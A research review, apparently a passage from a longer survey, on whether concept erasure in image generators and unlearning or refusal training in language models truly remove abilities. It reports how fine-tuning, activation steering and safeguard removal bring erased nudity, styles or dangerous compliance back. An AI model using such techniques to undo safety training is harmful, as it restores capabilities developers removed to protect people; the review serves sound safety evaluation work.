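In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) took models from which nudity had been erased and fine-tuned them on three sets of cartoon pictures, none of which showed overt nudity. The sets differ in how close they are to the erased concept. The first contains Pokémon, the second contains scenes from the manga series *Naruto*, and the third contains pictures from the fan-art site Danbooru, which the researchers chose because they lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe. The table shows the share of pictures in which a detector found exposed body parts.

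| Model | Before | Pokémon | *Naruto* | Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| ESD | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| SDD | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |

Nudity returned in every case, but much more strongly when the training pictures were closer to nudity. Training on Pokémon pictures raised ESD's nudity rate by 6 percentage points, while training on Danbooru pictures raised it by 28. A study that used only pictures like Danbooru's could therefore overstate the effect of unrelated training. The base model's rate fell slightly, so cartoon training doesn't make all models draw more nudity.

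Van Gogh's style also seemed to return. Kim and colleagues prompted models with the titles of famous paintings and his name. ESD reduced the CLIP similarity between pictures and prompts from 0.313 to 0.173, and training on Pokémon then raised it to 0.213, recovering a little over a quarter of the loss. Since a title such as *Starry Night* also describes a scene, some of this increase could come from pictures matching the scene rather than Van Gogh's style.

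The order of events is more informative than the final rates. When Kim and colleagues generated pictures every 200 training steps, nudity came back before the model had learned the cartoon style. They suggest that the weights first move back towards their original state and then adapt to the new pictures.

Kim and colleagues put the safety training into one LoRA adapter and kept it attached while they trained a second adapter on five photographs of sneakers. When they attached only the second adapter to the base model, 62% of the generated pictures were harmful, compared with 32% for a sneaker adapter trained without the safety adapter. The photographs contained no information about nudity, so the second adapter had apparently learned to counteract the safety training, possibly because the safety adapter also made the model slightly worse at ordinary pictures and undoing its effect was an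 easy way to reduce the training error.

### SPQR and the jump from 6.4% to 78.5%

*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of test into a benchmark, named for safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness. The first version, from November 2025, opens with an example in which the share of Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures labelled "NSFW" (not safe for work) rises from 6.4% to 78.5% after harmless fine-tuning. This is one example, not an average over erasure methods. The method was probably ESD, because the revised version of July 2026 reports a safety score of 0.936 for ESD, which corresponds to 6.4% unsafe pictures.

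Friedrich and colleagues' generator had no unsafe pictures in its training data, and harmless fine-tuning raised its rate of unsafe pictures by only 9 points, compared with 72 in the SPQR example. The comparison is rough because the prompts and detectors differed, but it suggests that fine-tuning's side effects explain only a small part of the rise in the SPQR example and that most of it came from an ability that model had kept.

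The revised benchmark covers eleven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the main test, Alam and colleagues trained all the denoiser's weights on about 5,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes, then gave the model harmful prompts. They checked their two detectors against the majority view of three people on 250 pictures. Averaged across types of harm, the detectors flagged 10% of the safe pictures and missed 11% of the unsafe ones.

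The robustness score is meant to be

R = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ))

where Δ is the increase in harmful output. A model that didn't change should score 0.5, but some published scores are close to 1, even for methods with almost no harmful output left to lose. They don't fit the formula and are useful only for ranking.

RECE scored highest (0.980), followed by UCE (0.942), EraseDiff and SalUn (both 0.726), and ESD (0.684). STEREO (0.383) scored higher than only AdvUnlearn and FMN. Most methods held up worse when the training captions were in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi. ESD's score, for example, fell to 0.291. The methods generally held up better when the training pictures were artworks or medical scans, and when the researchers trained a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights. UCE also scored higher than ESD on SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, so the difference between them isn't specific to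 one old model.

This ranking nearly reverses the results of the input tests. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, learned vectors brought back erased objects most often after UCE, and far more often after RECE than after STEREO. Lu and colleagues erased objects, while Alam and colleagues tested unsafe content. But Suriyakumar and colleagues found that UCE also resists fine-tuning when the targets are objects.

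UCE is therefore the easiest edit to bypass with a suitable input and one of the hardest to undo by accident. This makes sense because the captions of harmless training pictures rarely name the target, so nothing in the training restores the link that UCE changed. Unrelated training can provide evidence that a concept was suppressed, if the concept returns, but hardly any evidence that it was removed.

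### Edits that persist

*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that edits generally fail to survive fine-tuning, and includes results for UCE that look worse than those above. The researchers used UCE to remove unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on 1,220 *Naruto* pictures in three ways: by training all the weights, with LoRA, and with DoRA, a LoRA variant. People judged one picture for each of 50 prompts that tend to produce unsafe images. Some pictures could not be judged because the generator's built-in safety filter had replaced them with black ones.

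| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Judged unsafe | Blacked out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| After UCE | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| UCE, then all weights | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| UCE, then LoRA | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| UCE, then DoRA | 5 | 0 | 5 |

By the count of pictures that people judged unsafe, all three kinds of fine-tuning weakened the edit. But the filter had blacked out seven of the UCE model's pictures, and some of those were presumably unsafe. If all the blacked-out pictures count as unsafe, the edit survived DoRA and training of all the weights, and only LoRA largely reversed it. The filter makes mistakes, so the true effect is probably between these two results. On FLUX, where the filter blocked nothing, unsafe pictures fell from 11 to 3 after UCE and rose to 7 after fine-tuning, which fits a partial return, though the rise is only four pictures.

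Other edits largely persisted. ReFACT edits the text encoder and can make a generator draw a smartphone for the prompt "telephone", or a different person for the name of a public office. After LoRA or DoRA training on Stable Diffusion 1.4, between 75% and 84% of these edits still worked. He and colleagues also used UCE to reduce gender stereotypes in pictures of six professions. The edit moved their average gender-balance measure from 0.77 to 0.55, and after fine-tuning it was between 0.49 and 0.61, depending on the method. DreamBooth disturbed this edit least, which is unsurprising because in their set-up it added a new word and left the other weights unchanged.

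These edits give a word a new meaning and aren't meant to remove an ability, so their survival after fine-tuning isn't direct evidence about removal. It does show that fine-tuning doesn't automatically return a model to its original state. Whether an erased concept comes back must therefore depend partly on the kind of edit and on how the developer fine-tuned the model afterwards.

### Defences that aim to survive fine-tuning

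Kim and colleagues propose a defence called Modular LoRA, based on their finding that a new adapter learns to counteract the safety adapter. The developer detaches the safety adapter before fine-tuning, trains the new adapter on the base model, and then attaches both. In symbols, the final weights are

W = W₀ + S + F

where W₀ is the base model, S is the safety adapter and F is the new adapter, which the developer trained without S.

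They tested Modular LoRA on the same three cartoon sets. With ESD as the safety adapter, 4.5% of pictures showed exposed body parts at the start. Training the new adapter in the usual way raised that share to between 12.0% and 25.3%, while with Modular LoRA it ended between 2.5% and 8.5%. With SDD, the share fell from 3.7% to between 1.5% and 2.3%. Image quality hardly changed.

This is useful for a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but because it relies on gating, it works only if whoever does the fine-tuning cooperates. Kim and colleagues tested it only under that assumption.

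Another option is to erase the concept again after fine-tuning, though this also protects only against accidental recovery. In a small trial by Alam and colleagues, repeating the original procedure restored 86% of the earlier safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for FMN.

### A generator that had hardly seen any art

None of these experiments includes a model that never had the ability. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a model that had never been able to imitate artistic styles, though to study copyright and consent, not erasure. They asked whether a generator must have seen paintings to learn a painter's style from a few examples.

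The researchers who built Blank Canvas Diffusion started with a large collection of photographs and removed art in two stages. A keyword search of the captions removed 4.7% of the pictures, and a CLIP-based filter that checked the images for art removed 16.7%, leaving 9.11 million photographs. The model follows the design of Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the researchers trained its image compressor and denoiser from scratch. They also replaced CLIP with BERT, a text encoder whose training data may have included text about Van Gogh but no pictures by him.

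The filter missed some art. One of the researchers checked 10,000 pictures and, compared with 315 before filtering, found 71 with some kind of art afterward, or about 0.7%. At that rate, the full filtered set would contain roughly 65,000 such pictures. More than half of the 71 showed sculptures, most of the rest showed logos or installation art, and none showed a painting. Finding none is compatible with up to about 2,700 paintings in the full filtered set. By comparison, the researchers estimate that Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data included over 191 million pictures containing art.

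They then taught Blank Canvas the styles of 17 artists, one at a time, from 9 to 50 paintings each. For each artist, they trained a LoRA adapter for 1,000 steps to minimise

‖n − e(x, C\*)‖² + w‖e(x, C) − e₀(x, C)‖²

C is a description of the picture's content, C\* is the same description plus a made-up word for the style, e₀ is the model before adaptation, and w was 50. The first term trains the model to produce the style. The second keeps the model's behaviour unchanged when the prompt doesn't mention the style, so that the model doesn't turn every picture into a painting.

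The adapted model scored 0.34 on a measure of similarity to the artist's real paintings, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. People comparing the two preferred the adapted model's style 76.2% of the time. The adapted model had an unfair advantage because it had just trained on the artist's paintings. The important comparison for relearning is with Stable Diffusion 1.4 after training with the same kind of adapter on the same paintings. Those two models performed about equally in the user study.

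A model that had seen hardly any art learned a painter's style from a few examples about as well as a model that had seen a vast amount of art. So when an erased model regains a style after similar training, that doesn't show it had retained any of that style. This undercuts Liu and Zhang's conclusion about styles in particular.

Other methods did separate the two models. StyleAligned, which copies a style from a reference picture without any training, scored 0.47 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 0.22 on Blank Canvas. Textual inversion with Van Gogh's paintings produced his style in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not in Blank Canvas. Lu and colleagues' learned-vector test lacked this kind of control, and the comparison supports reading their results as evidence of suppression. A learned vector apparently can't supply a whole style to a model trained on nothing like it. But the evidence consists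 of example pictures for one painter, and the failure may be partly due to Blank Canvas's different text encoder or its much smaller training set.

The control also has limits as a test of relearning. It covers styles but not objects, faces or nudity, which may be harder to learn from a few examples. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues didn't include an erased model. They also removed nearly all art, while a retain-only model for Van Gogh would lose only his paintings and keep Monet's and Gauguin's. That model would probably learn Van Gogh's style even faster than Blank Canvas did, so quick relearning would be even weaker evidence that an erased model had kept the style.

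### Comparing the cost of relearning

*Opt-In Art* trained both models for a further 1,000 steps. Stable Diffusion 1.4 might have produced a recognisable Van Gogh after 50 steps and Blank Canvas after 800, but a comparison at the end would have missed this. A better measure is the difference between the number of steps an erased model needs to relearn a concept and the number a model never trained on that concept needs to learn it.

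None of these six studies reports that gap. Liu and Zhang report how long erased models took to recover the concept, but give no comparison. Kim and colleagues plot unsafe output against training steps, but only for models that once had the ability. Suriyakumar and colleagues come closest. In a toy model, they fine-tuned an exactly unlearned model alongside partly unlearned ones. The number of samples in the forbidden interval rose by about the same amount in all of them, so the increase alone couldn't distinguish a model that had kept part of the concept from one that had never had it.

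A well-funded laboratory could afford the experiment. Training Blank Canvas took 11,432 A100 GPU-hours, compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Researchers could train a second model with the same design on the same photographs plus a large collection of paintings, erase art from it, and then train both models on the same painter's work, measuring style similarity every few steps. Testing the removal of Van Gogh alone would require a third model, trained on every painter except him.

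## What the model's internal activations show

Fine-tuning changes an erased model's weights, so when a style returns, it is hard to tell how much of it the model had kept and how much it has just learned. Researchers can instead leave the weights alone and examine the activations. While the model responds to a prompt for a Van Gogh landscape, they can look for traces of his style in the activations, or alter them and see whether the style appears in the picture.

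### Reading a concept and changing it

Researchers usually look for a concept in a model's activations by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the prompt or picture contained the concept. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain information about the concept, but the model may be unable to use it. For instance, UCE leaves the text encoder unchanged, so a probe on the text vectors could distinguish "Van Gogh" from "Monet" perfectly even if the denoiser could no longer generate images at all.

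Failing to detect a concept in a model's activations is also inconclusive. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, explains that a linear probe may barely detect a concept that still influences the model's decisions. The information may be encoded nonlinearly, lie in other units, or have already affected later computation.

Xiang and colleagues recorded activations in four models, each with one concept erased by ESD: churches, parachutes, garbage trucks or tench. For each concept, they took 50 starting noises that reproduce pictures of it and ran them without a prompt through the model it had been erased from. The noises showed little grouping by concept, but the activations in the middle of the denoiser formed four distinct clusters. This is consistent with the models having kept the concepts. However, the noises came from pictures of the concepts, and a denoiser that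 had never learned about churches might also respond differently to noises from pictures of churches and of tench. Some of the separation may also come from differences between the four models.

Changing activations is a more direct test of ability. Researchers add something to the activations, or replace some of them with values from another model, and let the rest of the network finish the picture. If a church appears, the remaining layers can turn those activations into a church. But the change may have supplied part of the church, and it may have made the network work in an unusual way. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), altered activations often fall outside the range that a network produces naturally. In the paper's constructed examples, such activations switch on a normally unused pathway, yet the output still appears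 to confirm the researchers' hypothesis.

### An ability that ordinary prompts miss

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, used small diffusion models to show that a generator can have an ability before prompts bring it out. They trained the models on 32 by 32 pixel pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, 2,048 of each, and left out small blue circles. Each prompt was a few numbers specifying colour and size rather than text. They wanted to find out when, during 20,000 training steps, a model would become able to draw a small blue circle.

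Park and colleagues saved versions of each model during training and tested them in three ways. The simplest was to request a small blue circle in the ordinary way. They also requested a more extreme blue than the training data contained. The internal test changed the embedding h, the vector that the network computes from the request:

new h = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large

h_blue and h_large are the parts of the embedding that correspond to "blue" and "large", and α and β set the size of the change. The researchers tried four values of each. Both parts came from the model's own embeddings, so the test didn't use any pictures of small blue circles.

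In all five training runs, the internal change and the extreme request began to produce small blue circles at about 6,000 steps. Ordinary requests began to work at around 8,000 steps in some runs and failed in the others. Before about 6,000 steps, none of the methods worked. This control shows that adding "blue" and subtracting "large" is not enough to create the picture. The network must first have learned to vary colour and size separately.

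Park and colleagues then replaced the part of the network that computes the embedding in earlier versions of the model with the same part from the end of training. In some runs, versions from about the time that the internal change first worked could then draw small blue circles on an ordinary request. They had lacked a working link from the request to the ability. An edit such as UCE may instead break a link that used to work. The transplant failed in other runs, so a missing link doesn't explain every case.

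A similar gap appeared with photographs of celebrities. A model trained on men with and without hats, but only on women without hats, still did not draw women with hats on request after 2 million steps, though changing its activations made it draw them from about 500,000 steps. Both experiments tested new combinations of familiar things, however, and combining "small" and "blue" may be much easier for a generator than drawing a particular face or a French horn.

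In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) extended this work to pictures of one coloured shape partly covering another. They fitted a steering vector to pictures of the combination they wanted, then added it either to the encoded prompt or to the middle layer of the denoiser. When a property appeared in fewer than about 1% of the training pictures, success fell sharply, though less with steering than with prompts.

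In one experiment, models were trained on pictures in which squares appeared only behind other shapes, partly covered. The models failed when prompted for a red triangle behind a green square, which required drawing a whole square, but steering the encoded prompt succeeded more than half the time. Steering can therefore produce a combination that a model never saw, at least when the steering vector comes from pictures of that combination. Similar success in an erased model would not prove that it had kept the target.

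Steering can also fail to reveal an ability. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained some models with captions that left out properties such as the colour of the shape at the back. These models still drew different colours, but steering rarely made them draw the target colour. When the captions specified fewer than two of the four properties, steering produced the full target combination less than 30% of the time.

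### How SAE-Audit works

Shi and colleagues developed SAE-Audit to test whether a small change to a model's activations brings back an erased concept. They applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six erasure methods: ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE and two newer ones, SPEED and SDErasure. The 13 target concepts were four objects, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. Pairing each method with each concept gave 78 cases.

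For each concept, the researchers wrote 20 matched pairs of prompts. One prompt might ask for a cat on a busy city sidewalk and the other for a dog in the same place. The pairs covered five kinds of scene: three for building the test, one for choosing its strength and one for the final measurement. With ten random seeds per pair, there were 200 trials per concept. For the cat concept, a trial counted only if the base model drew a cat for the cat prompt but not for the dog prompt, and the erased model drew no cat for the cat prompt. Too few trials qualified in 11 of the 78 cases, mostly because the edit often failed to erase the concept, which left 67 cases.

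They next chose three of the denoiser's 38 blocks, which are groups of layers, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the base model's activations at each. They used no activations from the erased model, so the edit could not affect which features the autoencoder learned. Each feature then received the score

V = A(1 − R)

A is the average difference in the feature's activation between cat and dog prompts in the base model, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. R is the fraction of the difference that remains after the edit, limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose cat prompts raise a feature by 2.0 on average in the base model, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that A = 4. If they raise it by only 0.2 in the erased model, then R = 0.1 and V = 3.6. If they still raise it by 1.8, then R = 0.9 and V = 0.4. A high V means the feature responded strongly to cats before the edit and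 barely responds afterwards.

The ten highest-scoring features in each block, with their average differences in the base model, give a direction d. During generation, the software adds this direction to the erased model's activations:

new h = h + α·d

It adds the same direction d at every position, at every denoising step and for every test prompt. The researchers chose the strength α, between 0.5 and 32, using scenes set aside for that purpose. For the random control, they assigned the same values to 30 other features and used the same α. They counted a concept as recovered if its direction performed significantly better than the random one and restored the concept in at least 20 percentage points more of the pictures.

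### Which concepts came back

Shi and colleagues ran the whole test twice, using a different rule each time to choose the three blocks. Both rules favour blocks that respond strongly to the concept in the base model. One rule compares the response with how much it varies between trials, and the other with the usual size of the activations. The table shows how many cases met the criterion for recovery.

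| Concepts | Cases | Variation rule | Size rule | Either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| Styles | 19 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Characters and logos | 20 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Nudity | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| All | 67 | 22 | 37 | 40 |

Concepts came back in 40 of the 67 cases. This includes 26 of the 28 cases involving objects or nudity, and 14 of the 39 involving styles or copyrighted concepts. The total of 40 is generous because each case had two chances on the same test scenes. Results on test scenes had also influenced some earlier design choices. For these reasons, Shi and colleagues describe all these results as exploratory.

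The controls show that the choice of direction mattered. At the blocks chosen by the size rule, the selected features brought back the concept in 40% of pictures on average, compared with 4% for another concept's direction and 2% for random directions. At the blocks chosen by the variation rule, features the edit had weakened brought it back in 22% of pictures, compared with 4% for features the edit had left largely intact. Simply disturbing the erased model with a change of similar size would not explain these differences.

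The results also depend on which weights the edit changed. Concepts came back in 5 of 13 cases with ESD-u, which changes only weights outside the cross-attention layers. They came back in 35 of 54 cases with the other five methods, which changed only cross-attention weights. This makes sense, because those five methods left the rest of the denoiser unchanged.

Van Gogh's style did not meet the criterion in any of the three cases tested. The direction produced it in 12% of pictures after ESD-x, 15% after UCE and none after ESD-u. But a simpler direction, the average difference between all the base model's activations with and without the style, raised the rate after UCE to 65%, although many of these pictures had brushwork without a proper composition. A learned text vector brought the style back in every test picture after ESD-x. Shi and colleagues conclude that a failed test is "never a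 certificate that the concept is gone".

### Fresh scenes and human raters

To test the method more strictly, Shi and colleagues recreated the case in which UCE erased cats and fixed every setting before generating pictures of six new kinds of scene. They kept all 48 trials without checking whether the base model drew a cat.

A second trial used FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX, with the English springer spaniel erased by a method called Double Projections. The table shows how many pictures a detector counted as containing the target.

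| Model | Cats, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Spaniels, FLUX.1-schnell |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| Erased model | 0 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Erased model, random direction | 0 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Erased model, concept direction | 7 of 48 | 11 of 48 |

The cat result is a real effect but much weaker than the 76% for the same method and concept in the main experiment. The missing filter explains part of the drop, since the detector found cats in fewer than half of the base model's own pictures. But even if all seven recovered cats came from the 21 trials where the base model succeeded, the rate would be only a third. The gain over the random control was 14.6 percentage points, so this case would no longer count as recovered under the original criterion. On FLUX, the concept direction produced only three more spaniel pictures than the random direction, which produced two more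 than the erased model alone.

Three people also judged 20 pictures from each version of the cat model. A picture passed only if at least two of them each judged that it showed a recognisable cat, included the other things in the prompt, and had everything in the right relation to each other. Ten of the pictures made with the cat direction passed, compared with one made with the random direction and 16 from the base model. The raters recognised a cat in 12 of the pictures made with the cat direction.

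This is stronger evidence than a detector score that something like the original ability came back, though it covers only one concept and one erasure method. The raters' success rate is far above the detector's 7 of 48. The raters also recognised cats in 18 of the base model's 20 pictures, so either the detector was strict or the raters' sample was easier.

### Cat fur without a cat

Many pictures that fell below the detector's threshold still contained part of the target. With the cat direction, some were filled with fur, while others had an eye and a nose at the edge of the frame. Spider-Man appeared as a gloved hand in a web-shooting pose on a plain grey suit. Prompts for a truck sometimes produced box-shaped buildings.

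Some pictures that counted as recovered were hardly better. When ESD-x had erased bicycles, adding the direction at the blocks chosen by the size rule counted as recovering the bicycle in every test picture, but repeated bicycle frames filled the pictures. The prompts also asked for a person, and across the bicycle cases at those blocks, a detector found one in only 1% of pictures. Without the direction, the erased models had drawn the person almost every time.

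All five recovered styles were versions of Georges Seurat's style. Seurat painted in small dots, and the direction had mostly restored those dots. When the researchers added the option "a pointillist painting" to the style detector, Seurat's score after ESD-x fell from 94% to 19%, while the base model's score fell only from 88% to 75%.

These fragments may result from the design of the test, which adds the same direction everywhere in the picture. This can strengthen "fur" but can't specify where the ears go, so the erased model has to supply the arrangement. A fragment could mean either that the model has lost the ability to arrange the parts or that the added direction failed to trigger that ability.

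### Why the amount retained is still unknown

Shi and colleagues leave open how much the erased models retain, because both the features and the added direction come from the base model. They give three possible explanations for why adding the direction brings back a cat. The edit may have weakened the cat signal without destroying it, and the direction makes up the difference. The direction may bypass the edited layers and reach later ones that still work. Or the erased model may build something like a cat from the information in the direction.

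They also added the cat direction while prompting an ESD-x model for dogs. The detector found a cat in 29 of 40 pictures and a dog in 20. With a random direction, it found a cat in 3 and a dog in 35. The cat direction evidently supplies the instruction to draw a cat, and it also makes the model less likely to draw the dog in the prompt. The erased model must still supply some of the ability to draw a cat, but the test doesn't measure how much.

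The strength of the added direction doesn't measure this either. In an earlier set of 72 runs, every recovery needed α of at least 8, so the researchers added at least eight times the average difference that the chosen features showed in the base model. The erased model may have needed that much because little of the concept was left, or because 30 features carry only a small part of what the base model normally uses.

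The third explanation seems least troubling for UCE and other edits confined to cross-attention. These edits leave the other layers as they were in the base model, which can draw cats, so if a fairly simple nudge gets those layers to produce a cat, that is good evidence of suppression. ESD-u is harder to judge because it changed many of the layers that would have to turn the activations into a picture.

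Reading and changing also give different answers in these experiments. The features chosen under the variation rule distinguished cat prompts from dog prompts, or the equivalent, fairly well in the base model, with an average score of 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the erased models, the score was 0.55. Anyone who only read those features would conclude that the concept had almost vanished, yet adding to them often brought it back. (The low score is partly built in, because the researchers chose features that the edit had weakened.)

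### The same idea in image classifiers

Jang and colleagues used a similar test on image classifiers, which label pictures rather than generate them. They started with a classifier pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled pictures, and trained it further on the ten classes of a smaller dataset, CIFAR-10. They then applied twelve unlearning methods to make it forget birds.

A sparse autoencoder supplied the features specific to birds. Removing these features from the original classifier cut its accuracy on birds by at least 95 percentage points and hardly affected the other classes, so the classifier did rely on them. To test an unlearned classifier, the researchers ran each bird picture through both classifiers and changed each of the chosen features to

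new value = u + α(o − u)

where u is the feature's value in the unlearned classifier, o is its value in the original and α is 10. With α = 1, this would simply restore the original value. With α = 10, a feature that had fallen from 1.0 to 0.2 becomes 0.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 8.2, or more than eight times its original value.

The table shows accuracy on birds for some of the methods. The researchers restored the features at three layers, and the last column gives the best result.

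| Method | Before restoring | After restoring |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without birds | 0% | 99.6% |
| Random labels for birds | 0% | 100% |
| SalUn | 0% | 96.3% |
| SSD (weakens selected weights) | 1.3% | 48.3% |
| CF-K | 12.2% | 27.2% |
| EU-K (resets layers) | 0% | 0% |

Surprisingly, restoring the features worked even in the classifier retrained on CIFAR-10 without any bird pictures, raising its accuracy on birds from 0% to at least 95.7% at all three layers. In a classifier retrained on another dataset without petrol pumps, restoring the features raised accuracy on petrol pumps from 0% to as much as 99.0%.

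Jang and colleagues attribute this to features inherited from pretraining, since the "retrained" classifier also started from the version pretrained on ImageNet-21K. If so, the test correctly detected an ability the classifier had. EU-K supports this explanation because it resets layers, which destroys what they learned in pretraining.

Another possibility is that the test itself supplies the information about birds. The restored values come from a bird-recognising classifier run on the same picture, and the researchers amplify them tenfold. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found a related problem with model stitching, which feeds the activations of one network into a later part of another. They successfully stitched even clustered random noise to trained image classifiers. A later layer can therefore give the right labels even when the activations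 it receives lack the expected knowledge.

The bird label itself is another reason for doubt. Pretraining could have given the retrained classifier bird features, but it could hardly have linked them to the "bird" output among the ten CIFAR-10 classes. If the researchers gave the classifier a new output layer for those classes, the "bird" output never received a positive example during training. The amplified features might have produced the "bird" label only by lowering the scores of the other nine classes.

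EU-K's 0% is ambiguous for a similar reason. After a reset, the new layers may represent birds differently or respond differently to the old features. The original classifier's values might then have no useful effect, whether or not the reset classifier could still recognise birds. Both explanations for the retrained classifier could be partly right. To separate them, researchers could repeat the experiment with a classifier whose pretraining had also excluded birds. They could also insert the bird values while showing the retrained classifier a picture of a truck. If it answered "bird", the answer would have come from the inserted values.

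### Controls for an internal test

A sound test compares the concept's direction with other changes of the same size, including random directions and directions for other concepts. Researchers should also check whether their tools change the pictures even when no direction is added. In one of Shi and colleagues' trials, passing a UCE model's activations through a sparse autoencoder alone brought back cats in 16 to 34% of pictures, because the imperfect reconstruction disturbed the edit. Their main test avoids this by keeping whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

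Failing to restore an erased concept by changing activations in certain blocks is informative only if changing those blocks could have restored it. Shi and colleagues checked this in five cases by running the base model alongside the erased one and copying the base model's full activations into the chosen blocks at every step. This brought back cats in about 90% of pictures, but not Van Gogh's style after ESD-x or nudity after ESD-u. Because even the full activations did not restore those two concepts, the failure of a smaller change at the same blocks is no evidence of removal. Nudity did come back after ESD-u when the researchers used different blocks.

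The altered activations should also stay close to ones the network produces naturally. With SAE-Audit's direction, 0.42% of activation values fell outside the erased model's usual range, compared with 0.22% without it, but values that are each within range can still form an unnatural combination. Jang and colleagues report no such check for their tenfold amplification. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds pathways to real models to test methods for detecting changes that give the right output for the wrong reason. The pathways have no effect on ordinary prompts, so the researchers know in advance which changes are misleading.

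The most important control is again a model that never learned the concept, but it is hard to provide here. A generator trained from scratch without cats would arrange its activations differently, so a direction from another model would probably do nothing useful in it, even if it could easily make a cat from suitable information. Researchers could instead start with a generator that lacks the concept, such as Blank Canvas, train a copy of it on a painter's work, and then erase the style from the copy. The original, trained and erased versions would share much of their internal arrangement. If a direction from the trained version brought back the style in the erased one but did nothing in the original, the erased version must have kept something from its training.

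Reading the activations of retain-only models is also useful if the comparison covers several training runs, since the features a network learns vary from run to run. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) made this comparison for image classifiers after eight unlearning methods. Classifiers that did well on standard unlearning measures often lacked features that the retain-only ones had. The paper also proves, for a simple model, that deleting a tiny part of the data can make retraining produce a feature that the full model never had. An erased generator can therefore differ internally from both the base model and a retain-only one, and neither difference alone shows whether it can still paint like Van Gogh.

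## What the same tests show in language models

Developers use refusal training to stop a language model from complying with certain requests, and unlearning to remove the knowledge it would need to comply. Unlearning has therefore failed if that knowledge survives, whereas refusal training may still have worked.

### A wrapper around an old ability

Researchers can rarely list everything a chatbot could do before fine-tuning. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) therefore used small models with known abilities. They built some with Tracr, software that converts a short program directly into transformer weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. One task was to count how often a letter, such as *a*, appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned the model to count a different letter, such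 as *b*.

In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount. If every string has three more *b*s than *a*s, a model can count the *b*s by counting the *a*s as before and adding 3. The fine-tuned models tended to reuse the old ability with a small change. Jain and colleagues call this change a wrapper. If f is the old ability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)) for an input x.

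Deleting a few weights or neurons often made a model perform its old task again, and a linear probe could still recover the old answers from the model's activations. Further training on some of the original data restored the old ability within a few steps. Models trained on simple children's stories gave similar results.

However, the experiment's design made wrappers likely. Reusing the old ability helped the models do well on the fine-tuning data, and the researchers studied only fine-tuning with small weight updates, as is common in practice. They also counted a model as having an ability if a linear readout from any layer gave the right answers, even if the model couldn't act on them. None of the counting models learned to refuse anything, so the experiment supports the wrapper account of refusal only by analogy.

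Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied a setup closer to real refusal. They treated each request as a task applied to an object. "Design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are safe, but "design a bomb" is not, so safety depends on the combination of task and object. They trained small models on an artificial language with this structure, then tried three kinds of safety training to teach them to give an empty answer to unsafe combinations: imitation of safe answers, training on preferences between answers, and unlearning.

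With all three, the activations for safe and unsafe requests separated into two clusters. The training had changed the weights slightly, which pushed unsafe requests towards a layer's null space, the set of inputs that a matrix turns into zero. For example, the row (1, −1) turns (2, 0) into 2 but (2, 2) into 0. A layer can therefore block one request without losing its ability to process another. Prompts designed to get around the training produced activations closer to those of safe requests, so the block had little effect on them.

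The researchers also found separate clusters in the chat versions of Meta's openly available models Llama 2 (7 billion weights) and Llama 3 (8 billion). On their own, the clusters show only that the model distinguishes the two kinds of request, though they look a lot like gating. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that a linear probe could recognise medical words almost as well in models pretrained without them as in ordinary models. A model can therefore recognise a subject it has learned very little about.

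### Compliance and accuracy

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured compliance and knowledge separately to find out whether knowledge survives refusal training. They tested five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion, before and after removing the safeguards. Compliance was the share of dangerous open-ended questions that a model answered instead of refusing, as judged by another model. They measured knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on harmless facts related to hazardous ones.

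The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the questions about biological weapons, but with up to 95% after their safeguards were removed. Accuracy on the biology part of WMDP ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply compliance by accuracy to estimate what they call effective dangerous capabilities. When compliance rises from 5% to 95%, the product rises from 0.04 to 0.81 at 85% accuracy and from 0.03 to 0.52 at 55% accuracy. This increase therefore grows with model size, mainly because larger models know more.

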